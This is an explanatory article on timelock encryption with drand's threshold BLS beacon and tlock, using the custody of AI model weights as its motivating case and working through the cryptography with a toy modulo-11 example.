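# drand, the League of Entropy and tlock: timelock encryption and the custody of AI model weights

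## What does it mean to lock data until a future date?

Timelock encryption encrypts data so that nobody can read it before a chosen date and anybody with a copy can read it afterwards. One possible use is a promise about an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A company might promise outside researchers access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system, on a set date perhaps ten years away. If the company keeps the file itself until then, the researchers depend on its goodwill on that date, when it may have new owners or no longer exist. A lawyer could hold a copy for them, but could also refuse to hand it over or release it too soon. The researchers would do better to hold an encrypted copy now that they can decrypt on the date whether or not the company still agrees.

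Two existing tools, drand and tlock, together come close to locking data until a future date. drand is open-source software that a group of independent organisations, the League of Entropy, uses to jointly publish a random value every few seconds. tlock is an encryption scheme that uses those values as keys, so a file locked today can be opened once a particular future value is published.

### Keys, shares and beacons

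Encryption turns a file into unreadable data, called the ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. Conventional encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock the file. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, which the owner can share with everyone, but only the private key, which the owner keeps, can unlock it. Digital signatures use a similar pair. The owner combines a message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature, which nobody can forge without that key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message.

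Public-key methods suit short messages, so programmers use hybrid encryption for large files. The program picks a fresh random key of a few dozen bytes, encrypts the file with it using a fast conventional cipher, and then encrypts only that key with the public-key method. tlock does the same. Model weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but the researchers can store the encrypted file for ten years, and only the short key has to be kept from them.

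A group can hold a key jointly through secret sharing. According to the *Cryptography* page of drand's documentation, drand uses the cryptographer Adi Shamir's method. In a simple example, the secret is the height at which a straight line of random slope crosses the vertical axis, and each of five people gets one point on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. (The real scheme uses arithmetic modulo a large prime.) A curve of higher degree raises the number of people needed, which is called the threshold and written t of n. Whoever hands out the points still has to know the secret. Distributed key generation removes the need for such a person. Each participant deals out shares of their own random number, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. The master secret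 is the sum of all the random numbers, and no one ever sees it whole.

drand is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random values on a schedule for anyone to use and check, for instance to draw a lottery or pick an audit sample. Each organisation that runs a drand node, called an operator, uses its share of the master secret to sign the number of the current time step, called a round. Once there are enough of these partial signatures, they combine into one round signature, which determines the random value. Timelock encryption needs a value that nobody can compute today but that will appear at a known time, and whether the value is random hardly matters.

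### The missing clock

Ordinary encryption does not depend on the date. In *Time release crypto*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list for programmers and privacy activists interested in cryptography, Stewart (1995) wrote that algorithms "aren't timebound". If someone already has enough information to derive the decryption key later, that information is also enough to derive it now. This leaves two ways to lock data until a future date. A puzzle-based lock gives the reader all the information but makes deriving the key take years of computation. An agent-based lock withholds some of the information and relies on somebody to publish it on time.

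Tim May, a founder of the crypto-anarchist movement, proposed the earlier approach, which relies on agents, to the same mailing list in February 1993. His *Timed-Release Crypto* (1993) describes a message that should stay sealed for thirty years while both the ciphertext and its key are in circulation throughout. If the sender simply kept the key, this would be ordinary secrecy. May proposed splitting the key among independent escrow agents, businesses that hold sealed items for a fee, so that, say, any five of eight pieces would rebuild it. The agents would not know what they held, and rating agencies would plant test messages to catch any who looked inside.

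May's list of uses includes money for people in cryonic suspension and a case much like that of model weights, in which a software publisher puts source code in escrow and agrees to release it in ten years. May added that the publisher might lie. No later improvement in the lock removes this problem, because encryption determines when a file can be opened but gives the recipient no evidence of what is in it.

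The weak point is that the agents must still be in business and honest after thirty years, and May offered only reputation and fees to keep them so. May (1995) later described the proposal as "more conceptual than practical" in *Timed-release crypto and information economics*.

### A lock made of arithmetic

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes how to build a lock that needs no agents, which would avoid the problem. The goal was a message that nobody, including the sender, could decrypt until a set time had passed.

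Encrypting a message with a key short enough to find by trial and error in about the right number of years is unreliable, because a thousand computers can split the search and finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky guess can end it on the first day. Rivest and colleagues instead chose repeated squaring, a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number a. The solver must square a, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat the process on the result, for t squarings in all. The final number, a^(2^t) mod n, masks the key to the message.

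The maker knows p and q, and can therefore reduce 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and then do one quick exponentiation. For example, p = 5 and q = 11 give n = 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40. Take a = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times modulo 55, getting 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker reduces 2^10 = 1024 modulo 40 to 24 and computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the solver cannot find p and q and has to do every squaring. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

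Such a lock requires a set amount of computation, so it is poorly suited to opening data on a specific date. The delay begins only when somebody starts computing, so a ten-year puzzle left untouched for five years opens after fifteen. Somebody also has to keep a machine running until the puzzle is solved. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best for delays under a month, and preferred agents where exact timing mattered.

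Rivest nevertheless designed a long puzzle, LCS35, which was meant to take 35 years to solve. In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, to be opened when someone solved the puzzle. Rivest later explained the sizing in a talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second and that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that, which led to a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings. At the 1999 speed, the puzzle would have taken roughly 850 years, so the 35-year estimate depended almost entirely on the growth forecast and on the solver buying the next fastest computer every year, an assumption MIT News relayed from the *Boston Globe*.

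Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019, about fifteen years ahead of plan. He used an ordinary desktop processor and a free arithmetic library. The computation took three years and three months according to Rivest (2019), *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. On 10 May a team called Cryptophage reached the answer after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Those times imply roughly 780,000 squarings a second for Fabrot and 15 million for Cryptophage, whereas Rivest's growth curve had allowed for about 66,000 by 2019.

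"Fifteen years early" therefore makes the lock sound stronger than it was. As far as anyone knows, neither of these solvers was working on it for most of the twenty years it held, and a determined team with the right chip needed two months. Gwern's *Time-lock encryption* reports an estimate that a chip built only for this task might need about six days. It also records a 2013 guess that stalling processor speeds would stretch the puzzle far beyond 35 years, so the error could go in either direction. No one found a way to skip a squaring, but the forecast of how fast people would square numbers was wrong, and the opening date of a lock meant to last decades depends on that forecast.

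Rivest has since published a successor to LCS35. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) estimates that the new puzzle will take at least fifteen years to solve, until 2034. It requires 2^56 squarings (ScienceBlogs, *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle*, 2019), about 900 times as many as LCS35.

### Publishing a key on schedule

The 1996 paper also improved on May's agents, who had to store something for every customer. Tlock descends from this less famous half of the paper, in which the agents store nothing for customers. Each agent publishes a fresh secret value at regular times, such as every hour, and on request encrypts small items under a value it has not yet revealed. A user splits the file's key into shares and has each agent encrypt one share under the value it will publish at the chosen hour. Once the agents publish those values, anyone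 can decrypt the shares and rebuild the key.

In one variant, the user does not have to contact the agents. Each agent publishes a list of public keys, one for every future date, and releases the matching private key when the date arrives. A list with one key for each day of the next fifty years is about 3.6 megabytes.

Other researchers refined the idea over the next decade. Hewlett-Packard described a "Time Vault" service in 2002. In *Scalable, Server-Passive, User-Anonymous Timed Release Cryptography*, Chan and Blake argued that puzzles give only coarse and uncontrollable release times, and designed a server that gives exact ones. In *Time-Lapse Cryptography* (2006), Rabin and Thorpe replaced the single server with a network of parties who generate each key pair jointly. The network publishes the public key immediately. The private key exists nowhere until the parties construct it on the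 release date, and they then publish it even if the sender regrets the message. Rabin and Thorpe imagined a public utility that would issue such keys in a continuous stream.

Nobody seems to have built a dedicated institution for this. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses an existing one, the League of Entropy, which was already signing round numbers on a fixed schedule to produce randomness. The signature for a round can also serve as the private key for anything a user has locked to that round. Users need only the network's public key to lock a file, and the operators do no extra work and need not know that the file exists.

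Gailly and colleagues chose agents because puzzles are so vulnerable to unforeseen advances in hardware and algorithms, citing LCS35 as an example. An agent-based lock also opens on a calendar date, and the reader only has to fetch a short string. drand's *Timelock Encryption* makes the stronger claim that hardware has made puzzles ineffective and that they waste energy. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Puzzles still have an advantage, because no group of people can open one just by agreeing to, and no group has to survive for it to open.

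tlock gives up both. Its users have to trust that there will never be a threshold of dishonest operators, and that a threshold of honest ones will still be signing when the date comes.

### Too soon, or never

When a single key unlocks a file, the file's release depends on whoever holds that key. In 2010 WikiLeaks released an encrypted 1.4-gigabyte "insurance file", which thousands of people downloaded. Most observers assumed that some WikiLeaks supporters held the key and would publish it if anything happened to the founder, Julian Assange. Gwern points out that any one of those supporters could leak the key on a whim, and that a sole keyholder might lose it or decide to keep silent.

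Secret sharing makes early opening and failed release less likely, but both remain possible. Under May's five-of-eight rule, any five agents who conspire can read the message at any time, and if four disappear, the remaining four can never read it. In general, if recovering the message requires t of n shareholders, any t acting together can open it early, and losing n − t + 1 of them prevents its release.

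drand's own documentation acknowledges both dangers. A malicious threshold of operators could generate every future round signature, and so open everything that anyone has locked to the network. If the League shuts down, its members would delete their keys, and a file locked to a later round would stay shut unless someone broke the cryptography itself, for instance with a quantum computer. For the company and its researchers the first failure means that the weights are out years ahead of time, with no way to recall the copies. After the second, the researchers own a very large file of noise, and they are back to asking the company for the weights.

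## How does drand produce a new public signature every three seconds?

The network's master secret is a very large number that the operators hold only in shares. They sign every round without ever putting the shares together. Who can use the secret determines whether a locked file opens on time, too soon or never.

A toy network with three operators, any two of whom can sign, is small enough to work through by hand. It does all its arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A real drand network uses a 77-digit prime number, p, instead of 11.

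### Splitting a number and getting it back

In Shamir's scheme, a dealer who wants any t of n operators to be able to recover a secret s picks random numbers a₁ to aₜ₋₁ and writes down the polynomial

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Operator i receives the share sᵢ = q(i). The secret is q(0), which no operator receives because none is numbered 0. If the secret is 7 and the dealer's random number is 3, the polynomial is 7 + 3x. Operators 1, 2 and 3 then get the shares 10, 2 and 5, where 2 and 5 are the remainders when 13 and 16 are divided by 11.

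Any t operators can work back to q(0) with Lagrange interpolation, the standard formula for finding a polynomial from points on it. At zero, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the shares:

s = Σ λᵢsᵢ (mod p), where λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participating operator j

For operators 1 and 3, λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. So λ₁ is 3 × 6 = 18, which reduces to 7. The same steps give λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) = 5. The weighted sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which reduces to 7.

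The weights depend only on which operators take part, so anybody can compute them without seeing a share. drand's signing step relies on this.

### Checking the shares

A dishonest dealer could hand out shares that don't lie on a single polynomial, so different pairs of operators would recover different secrets. drand guards against this with a method by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, which lets each operator check a share without learning the secret.

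The check needs an operation that is easy to do but infeasible to undo, which elliptic curves provide. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get another. Adding k copies of a fixed public point, g₂, gives the point kg₂. A computer can do this almost instantly by repeated doubling, even when k has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from g₂ and kg₂. The multiples of g₂ repeat every p steps, so their multipliers add modulo p, as the shares do.

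Along with the shares, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial: A₀ = sg₂, A₁ = a₁g₂, and so on. Operator i then checks that

sᵢg₂ = A₀ + iA₁ + i²A₂ + … + iᵗ⁻¹Aₜ₋₁

In the toy network the commitments are 7g₂ and 3g₂. Operator 3, who holds the share 5, computes 7g₂ + 3 × 3g₂ = 16g₂. The cycle repeats every eleven steps, so 16g₂ is the same point as 5g₂ and the share passes the check. A share of 6 would fail. An operator could find the toy network's secret by trying all eleven multiples, but the real cycle is far too long for that.

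### A secret with no dealer

Feldman's check prevents the dealer from handing out false shares undetected, but the dealer still knows that the secret is 7. drand therefore uses Torben Pedersen's form of distributed key generation.

Suppose operator 1 picks the polynomial 2 + x, operator 2 picks 4 + 5x and operator 3 picks 1 + 8x. Operator 1 keeps 3 from its own polynomial and receives 9 from each of the others. The total is 21, or 10 modulo 11, which is the share it had before. The shares match because the three polynomials add up to 7 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11. The master secret is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but each operator knows only one of the three numbers. Anyone can add the published commitments 2g₂, 4g₂ and 1g₂ to get the network's public key, S = sg₂ = 7g₂.

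The operators run this as a scheduled ceremony. According to drand's *Concepts*, each node first encrypts its shares to their recipients and sends them out with its commitments. The recipients then report whether their shares passed Feldman's check. If a recipient complains, the dealer must publish the disputed share so that every node can check it. If the dealer can't, the other nodes leave it out of the sum. Each phase has a time limit, such as 30 seconds, but the nodes move on sooner if they have heard from everyone.

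Before any of this, one operator acts as coordinator, collects everyone's long-term public keys, and sends out the list of members and the threshold. drand's *Security Model* assumes that the coordinator is fully honest at this stage, so the other operators have good reason to check the list through another channel.

Pedersen's method also has a weakness that lets cheating operators bias which master secret it produces. They wait for everyone's commitments, work out the public key with and without an accomplice's contribution, and get the accomplice disqualified if they prefer the result without it. They still don't learn the secret. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) note in *Chainlink DKG* that the bias is harmless for threshold versions of Schnorr, a common signature method, but makes threshold versions of ECDSA, another common method, insecure. The developers of drand believe it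 is harmless for their own signatures too, although they acknowledge in drand's documentation that a strict proof was missing for this exact case. I expect it to do little harm to a timelock, since a secret chosen with a slight bias from among 77-digit numbers is still far too hard to guess.

The more serious attack is the reason the League keeps its thresholds only just above half. The security firm Sigma Prime describes how a dealer isn't bound to a polynomial until enough recipients have checked their shares against it. If there are enough attackers, one of them can choose a polynomial last, cancel out everyone else's contribution and learn the whole secret. With n operators and polynomials of degree d (a threshold of d + 1), the attack takes n − d + 1 dishonest participants. Among ten operators with a threshold of six, that means six attackers, who could sign anything anyway. With a threshold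 of eight, it takes only four. A higher threshold, which seems to make early opening harder, therefore makes the founding ceremony easier to subvert.

### Signing a round

drand uses BLS signatures, which take their name from the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham. A hash function H turns a message m into a point H(m) in a second group of curve points, G₁ (g₂ and the public key belong to a group called G₂). Someone who held the whole master secret would sign by multiplying that point:

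σ = sH(m)

In drand nobody holds s, so operator i multiplies by its share to make a partial signature, σᵢ = sᵢH(m). The weights that recover the secret from the shares also recover the full signature from the partial ones:

σ = Σ λᵢσᵢ = (Σ λᵢsᵢ)H(m) = sH(m)

Operators 1 and 3 of the toy network send out 10H(m) and 5H(m). Anyone who receives both can compute 7 × 10H(m) + 5 × 5H(m) = 95H(m), which is 7H(m). Someone holding the number 7 would have made the same signature, but no one has had to work out the 7, and the shares stay on the operators' machines.

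When a round begins, each node sends its partial signature to all the others. They check it against the sender's public share, Sᵢ = sᵢg₂, which they can derive from the ceremony's commitments, so an invalid partial signature can't corrupt the result. Once a node has t valid partial signatures, it combines them into the round signature, which public servers called relays pass on to users.

drand can produce a signature every three seconds because its nodes don't have to exchange several messages to agree on a value, as machines in many distributed systems do. Each node can send only one valid partial signature for a given round, so one message from each of t nodes is enough, and the messages can arrive in any order. The nodes' clocks need to agree only roughly.

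The clock also determines the round number:

round = ⌊(now − start time) / period⌋ + 1

quicknet, the three-second network, started on 23 August 2023 and gets through 28,800 rounds a day. Anyone can therefore work out today which round will fall on a date ten years away: it is about 105 million rounds from now. If too few nodes are online to sign, the round number on the clock runs ahead of the signatures. Once enough nodes return, they work through the missing rounds in order. quicknet's settings, which drand (2023) published before the launch, allow two seconds for each round during this catch-up, so a network that stops for an hour needs about two more hours to recover.

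### Checking a signature in public

Users need to be able to tell a genuine round signature from a fake without trusting the relay that served it. BLS signatures allow this through a pairing, written e, a function that takes one point from G₁ and one from G₂ and returns an element of a third group. Its useful property is that multipliers on either point come out as exponents:

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)ᵃᵇ

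A multiplier can therefore move from one point to the other without changing the result. To check a signature, the user tests whether

e(H(m), S) = e(σ, g₂)

The secret multiplier s enters the left side through the public key S = sg₂ and the right side through the signature σ = sH(m). Both sides equal e(H(m), g₂)ˢ, or e(H(m), g₂)⁷ in the toy network, and the user can compare them without knowing s. A forged signature would give a different value on the right.

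The check takes only the public key, the round number and the signature, so a computer program can do it unattended. drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025) describes a trial program on the Ethereum blockchain that checked quicknet's round 20,986,100, which was due almost two years after the network started. The developer warned that the program was unaudited and not meant for real use.

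### Why the operators can't choose the result

A BLS signature depends only on the message and the key, so drand's operators cannot get a different random value by signing the same message again. With ECDSA, the signer needs a fresh random number for each signature, so a dishonest signer could keep signing the same message until a signature suited them, to rig whatever depends on the random value.

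The choice of signers doesn't change the signature either. Operators 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and 10, and their partial signatures 10H(m) and 2H(m) combine to 40H(m), which is again 7H(m). The round's random value is a hash of the signature, usually computed with SHA-256, so nobody can adjust the value at that step.

According to drand, a misbehaving operator who knocks enough other nodes offline could still become the last signer needed, see the result before everyone else and delay it. The delay would not change the signature, whereas in a scheme that adds up random contributions from each participant, the last one to reveal can change the total by staying silent.

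The signature for a round in 2036 is therefore already fixed, although nobody can compute it until a threshold of operators signs. It can serve as the key to a timelock, provided the person locking the file knows today which message the operators will sign.

### Chained and unchained rounds

drand's original network, called default, doesn't meet that condition. It runs in chained mode, in which the operators sign a hash of the round number r together with the previous round's signature:

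m = SHA-256(σᵣ₋₁ ‖ r)

The symbol ‖ means that the two values sit end to end. To know the message for a round next year, a user would need the signature just before it, which in turn depends on the one before that. In unchained mode the operators sign a hash of the round number alone:

m = SHA-256(r)

Cloudflare, an internet company that runs one of the public relays, notes that anyone can compute this message for any future round. People who compute it still can't sign it. tlock works only with unchained rounds because the sender has to use the future round's message to encrypt.

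Chaining gives no real protection against dishonest operators, as drand's announcement of quicknet argues. A coalition would have to compute every round in between to reach a distant one, but with a threshold of shares it can rebuild the master secret and run the chain forward on its own computer. Ten years of 30-second rounds on the default network come to about 10.5 million signatures, which an ordinary machine could produce in hours.

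Unchained rounds are also easier to use, because a user can check any one of them without fetching its predecessor.

### Replacing the operators

Some of the organisations that run the network will probably shut down before a ten-year timelock ends. Resharing lets the operators transfer the same master secret to a new group without reconstructing it. The new group can overlap with the old one or share no members with it, and it can use a different threshold.

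Each old operator i takes part as a dealer, and the secret it deals is its own share. It picks a polynomial fᵢ(x) that starts with sᵢ and has random coefficients after that, as many as the new threshold requires, and sends fᵢ(j) to each new operator j. The new operator combines what it receives with the old group's weights:

s′ⱼ = Σ λᵢfᵢ(j) (mod p)

Suppose that operators 1 and 3 of the toy network, who hold the shares 10 and 5, pick the polynomials 10 + x and 5 + 2x. Their weights are still 7 and 5, so the combined polynomial is 7(10 + x) + 5(5 + 2x) = 95 + 17x, which is 7 + 6x modulo 11. The new shares are 2, 8 and 3. For example, new operator 1 receives 0 and 7 and computes 7 × 0 + 5 × 7 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11.

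The constant term is still 7, so the public key is still 7g₂ and every future round signature is the same as it would have been. New operators 1 and 3 sign with 2H(m) and 3H(m), and the weights give 14H(m) + 15H(m) = 29H(m), or 7H(m) again. Every operator could change in the next ten years, and the researchers' encrypted model weights would still open on the same round.

Combining an old share with a new one doesn't recover the secret, 7. The old share 10 and the new share 3 give 7 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 85, which leaves 8 when divided by 11. But two old shares still give 7, so retired operators have to delete theirs for the handover to protect anything.

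New operators also need to check that a dealer is passing on its real share. They compare the first commitment to the dealer's polynomial with the dealer's existing public share Sᵢ, and reject the dealing if the two differ.

A resharing works only if a threshold of the old group and a threshold of the new group are online and honest. If too many old operators have gone, the others can't hand over the secret. They can generate a fresh key, but signatures made with it can't unlock files locked under the old public key.

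The margin can shrink unnoticed between ceremonies, as it did on drand's testnet, a separate set of networks for testing software, before an outage in February 2024. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, reports that twelve operators had joined the previous resharing nine months earlier, with a threshold of seven. Two failed to complete it because of software faults, a third fell behind on upgrades, and a fourth overwrote its own key by mistake. That left eight working nodes, so losing two more would have stopped the network. Faults in a new version then cut connections between the nodes, three of the test networks stopped for about 45 minutes in total, and the team abandoned the ceremony.

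Version 2 of the drand software lets members join a resharing ceremony at any point over a week. Before that, everyone had to be online at the same hour, which was the middle of the night for some members. The flexibility matters more now that the League has planned a ceremony for each quarter of 2026, according to Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*.

The same release also contained a dangerous flaw. Because a resharing can change both the members and the threshold, the software must check that each operator has agreed to the new terms. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, explains that from June 2024 one operator could send commands to another operator's node and accept the terms on its behalf. A rogue member could have reshared repeatedly, removing others and lowering the threshold until its own nodes were enough to recover the master secret. A League member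 reported the flaw in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on a major network, because the repeated ceremonies would have been obvious. The mathematics of resharing was sound and an audit had covered the cryptographic changes, but neither stopped a node from accepting another operator's commands.

### The League's three networks

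The League runs three main networks, each with its own master secret, according to drand's *Getting Started*.

| Network | Period | Mode | Scheme | Curve | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 30 seconds | chained | pedersen-bls-chained | BLS12-381 | 96 bytes |
| quicknet | 3 seconds | unchained | bls-unchained-g1-rfc9380 | BLS12-381 | 48 bytes |
| evmnet | 3 seconds | unchained | bls-bn254-unchained-on-g1 | BN254 | 64 bytes |

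The default network's signatures are twice as long as quicknet's because the network puts its signatures in G₂, where a point takes 96 bytes, and its public key in G₁, where a point takes 48. This arrangement suits systems that store many public keys and merge many signatures into one. A drand network has one public key and keeps adding signatures, so quicknet's designers swapped the groups. Over a year's 10.5 million rounds, the swap saves each node about half a gigabyte. The "rfc9380" in the name of quicknet's scheme refers to the published standard for turning a message into a curve point, which quicknet's short-lived predecessor, fastnet, failed to follow.

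evmnet exists because many blockchains can check signatures only on BN254, an older curve. drand's developers describe BLS12-381 as both faster and more secure, so although evmnet's unchained rounds would also permit a timelock, quicknet is the better choice for a file that has to stay shut for years.

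## How does tlock encrypt a file to a future round?

A user who wants to lock a file until 2046 can already work out which message drand's operators will sign on the chosen date, but not what the signature will be. tlock encrypts the file so that this future signature will open it. It uses a kind of encryption in which the public key exists years before anyone computes the private key. Ordinary public-key encryption wouldn't work because whoever generates the key pair has the private key from the start.

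### Encrypting to a name

In 1984 Adi Shamir asked for a public-key system in which any text, such as an email address, could serve as a public key. With this system, called identity-based encryption, Alice could write to bob@company.com without looking up Bob's key, and even before Bob had one. Bob would get his private key from a trusted office, the private key generator, which would use one master secret to derive the private key for any name. Boneh and Franklin wrote in *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing* (2003) that the early proposals all had serious drawbacks. They built a practical system from pairings, which they first presented in 2001.

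In their system, the generator picks a secret number s and publishes s times a fixed curve point as the public key for the whole system. The private key for a name is

d = sH(name)

drand's round signature is σ = sH(m), which is the same formula with the round's message m in place of the name. So if a sender encrypts to the "name" m, the round signature is the private key.

The cryptographer Moni Naor observed that any identity-based encryption system can also produce signatures. The signer treats the message as a name and uses the private key for that name as the signature, which only the holder of the master secret can make. Applying this method to Boneh and Franklin's system gives BLS signatures. tlock does the reverse, using a BLS signature as the private key for the message it signs.

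Boneh and Franklin noticed that their system could encrypt messages to a future date. If Alice adds a date to Bob's address, Bob can't read her message until the generator gives him the key for that day. They also showed that a group of servers could hold the master secret as t-of-n shares. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) combines these ideas in a design where a group jointly holds the master secret and publishes the private key for each moment when that moment arrives. Because that network would have no fixed pace, the group would publish a small set of keys at each step so that senders wouldn't have to guess its speed years ahead. drand has a fixed pace, so one key per round is enough. Gailly and colleagues credit the computer scientist Bryan Ford with the idea of combining threshold BLS signatures with identity-based encryption.

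With email, this approach lets the private key generator read everyone's messages. In tlock, any threshold of operators has the same power until the round arrives and they publish the key to everyone.

### The three parts of a locked key

tlock locks only a short key, 16 bytes long, which in turn unlocks the file. Call this file key M. The sender needs the network's public key S = sg₂, the message m for the chosen round, and three more hash functions, H₂, H₃ and H₄, whose outputs look random. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same string twice restores the original, so a random string can serve as a mask.

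To lock M, the sender's computer does the following:

1. Compute the round's public key, Q = e(H(m), S).
2. Pick a random string z, as long as M.
3. Compute a number r = H₃(z, M). (Here r is a one-off secret, not the round number.)
4. Compute U = rg₂.
5. Compute V = z ⊕ H₂(Qʳ).
6. Compute W = M ⊕ H₄(z).

The locked key consists of U, V and W. W is the file key masked with a value made from z, and V is z masked with a value made from Qʳ. U encodes r, but nobody can extract r from it.

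Once the operators publish σ, anybody with a copy can reverse the process:

1. Compute z = V ⊕ H₂(e(σ, U)).
2. Compute M = W ⊕ H₄(z).
3. Compute r = H₃(z, M) and check that rg₂ equals U. If it doesn't, reject the result.

This works because the sender and the reader compute the same value by different routes. The pairing turns multipliers into exponents, so the sender has

Qʳ = e(H(m), sg₂)ʳ = e(H(m), g₂)ˢʳ

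and the reader has

e(σ, U) = e(sH(m), rg₂) = e(H(m), g₂)ˢʳ

The sender knows r but not s, and uses the public key, which was computed from s. The reader knows neither r nor s, but has U, which was computed from r, and σ, which was computed from s.

The toy network, with its master secret of 7 and arithmetic modulo 11, can illustrate the steps. Suppose the file key is 1001, the random z is 0110, and H₃ gives r = 4. Then U = 4g₂. The round's public key is e(H(m), g₂)⁷, and raising it to the power 4 gives an exponent of 28, which is 6 modulo 11. If H₂ turns that value into 1100, V is 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010. If H₄ turns z into 1110, W is 1001 ⊕ 1110 = 0111.

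When the round comes, the operators publish 7H(m). The reader pairs it with 4g₂, which gives the exponent 28 again and therefore the same mask, 1100. Removing this mask from V recovers 0110, which leads to the second mask, 1110. Removing the second mask from W gives 1001.

Before the round, a stranger sees 7g₂, 4g₂ and H(m) but can't combine them into the exponent 28. A threshold of operators could open the lock early with s, and a sender who kept r could open it at any time or let someone else do so. The algorithm that Gailly and colleagues published returns r to the sender along with the locked key, so whether the sender can still open the lock depends on what the software does with r, though the sender often has the original file anyway.

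Gailly and colleagues wrote their algorithm for the League's older arrangement, in which the public key is in G₁ and the signatures are in G₂. Their version of the equation is e(P, H(round))ʳ = e(U, π), where P is the public key and π is the signature. quicknet swaps the two groups, and the steps above follow quicknet. The Go code has a separate function for each arrangement, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. The swap moves U into G₂, which doubles its length to 96 bytes. V and W take 16 bytes each, so the locked key is 128 bytes.

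### Checking for tampering

Boneh and Franklin first describe a simpler system without z or the final check, in which the sender hides M directly under H₂(Qʳ). Someone who intercepts the ciphertext can't read it but can change it, because flipping a bit of the hidden message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker might also persuade a holder of the private key to decrypt an altered copy, and learn the original from the answer.

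The full system makes r depend on the message, using a conversion devised by the cryptographers Fujisaki and Okamoto. In the toy example, suppose someone changes the last bit of W, so that 0111 becomes 0110. The reader then recovers 1000 instead of 1001, and H₃ turns the altered key into a different number, say 9. Since 9g₂ doesn't equal U, the reader's software rejects the ciphertext.

The check shows only that U, V and W belong together. Anyone can lock a different file to the same round, and the result will also pass. A recipient who needs to know who locked the file also needs an ordinary digital signature from the sender. Gailly and colleagues suggest putting one inside the locked message in their variant for blockchains.

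They also think the check is stronger than a timelock needs, because only a threshold of operators could decrypt anything for an attacker before the round, and afterwards everyone can decrypt everything. They planned a faster version without the check. For a file that has to survive years of copying between disks, the check seems worth the small slowdown.

### From 16 bytes to a terabyte

tlock encrypts the file with age, an open-source tool by the programmer Filippo Valsorda. age uses hybrid encryption. It encrypts the file with the ChaCha20-Poly1305 cipher and puts an encrypted copy of the file key in a short header. Each encrypted copy is called a stanza. The developers added a new type of stanza, which holds the round number, a fingerprint of the drand network called the chain hash, and the encrypted file key (drand, 2023).

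Anyone can read the header, so a locked file reveals its opening time. In June 2023 drand posted a timelocked message on Bluesky. Decoding its first lines gives round 2,760,341 and the chain hash of fastnet, the network that quicknet later replaced. That round fell at exactly 11:57 UTC on 5 June, about a minute after the first part of the post went up.

A file can carry several stanzas, each wrapping the same file key for a different recipient. Any one stanza is enough to open the file, so adding another doesn't restrict access further. A sender who wants only one person to read the file after the date can encrypt it to that person's public key before timelocking it. Otherwise anyone can decrypt the file after the date, which matters a great deal for model weights.

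The chain hash ties the file to one network, so a quicknet signature can't open a file locked under fastnet's public key.

A terabyte of weights and a one-line message need the same 128-byte lock, and the network does no extra work for either. To open a file, a reader downloads a 48-byte signature, which also opens every other file locked to the same round. Rabin and Thorpe's earlier service would have had to do work for each ciphertext, according to Gailly and colleagues, as do Ferveo and Shutter, two systems that hide blockchain transactions by encrypting them to a threshold network.

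The locking step is also quick. Gailly and colleagues timed their two implementations on a 12-core desktop processor, the AMD Ryzen 9 5900X. The Go version locked 539 keys a second and unlocked 1,014. The TypeScript version, which can run in a web browser, locked 26 a second and unlocked 56, so locking a key took 38 milliseconds, about the shortest delay a person notices. They took these measurements before the League swapped the groups, which they expected to slow the scheme somewhat. Even a tenfold slowdown would hardly matter to someone locking one file, because they lock only one key and spend far longer encrypting the file itself.

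Speed matters more to a blockchain that has to decrypt thousands of items each round. The round's public key Q is the same for everything locked to that round, so senders can compute it once and reuse it. Each item has its own U, so decryption needs a separate pairing for each one. Gailly and colleagues left a faster way of decrypting many items at once to future work.

### Finding the round for a date

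The sender needs quicknet's exact start time to turn a date into a round number. The documentation of Garaga, a library for blockchain programs, gives it as 1692803367 in Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970), which is 15:09:27 UTC on 23 August 2023.

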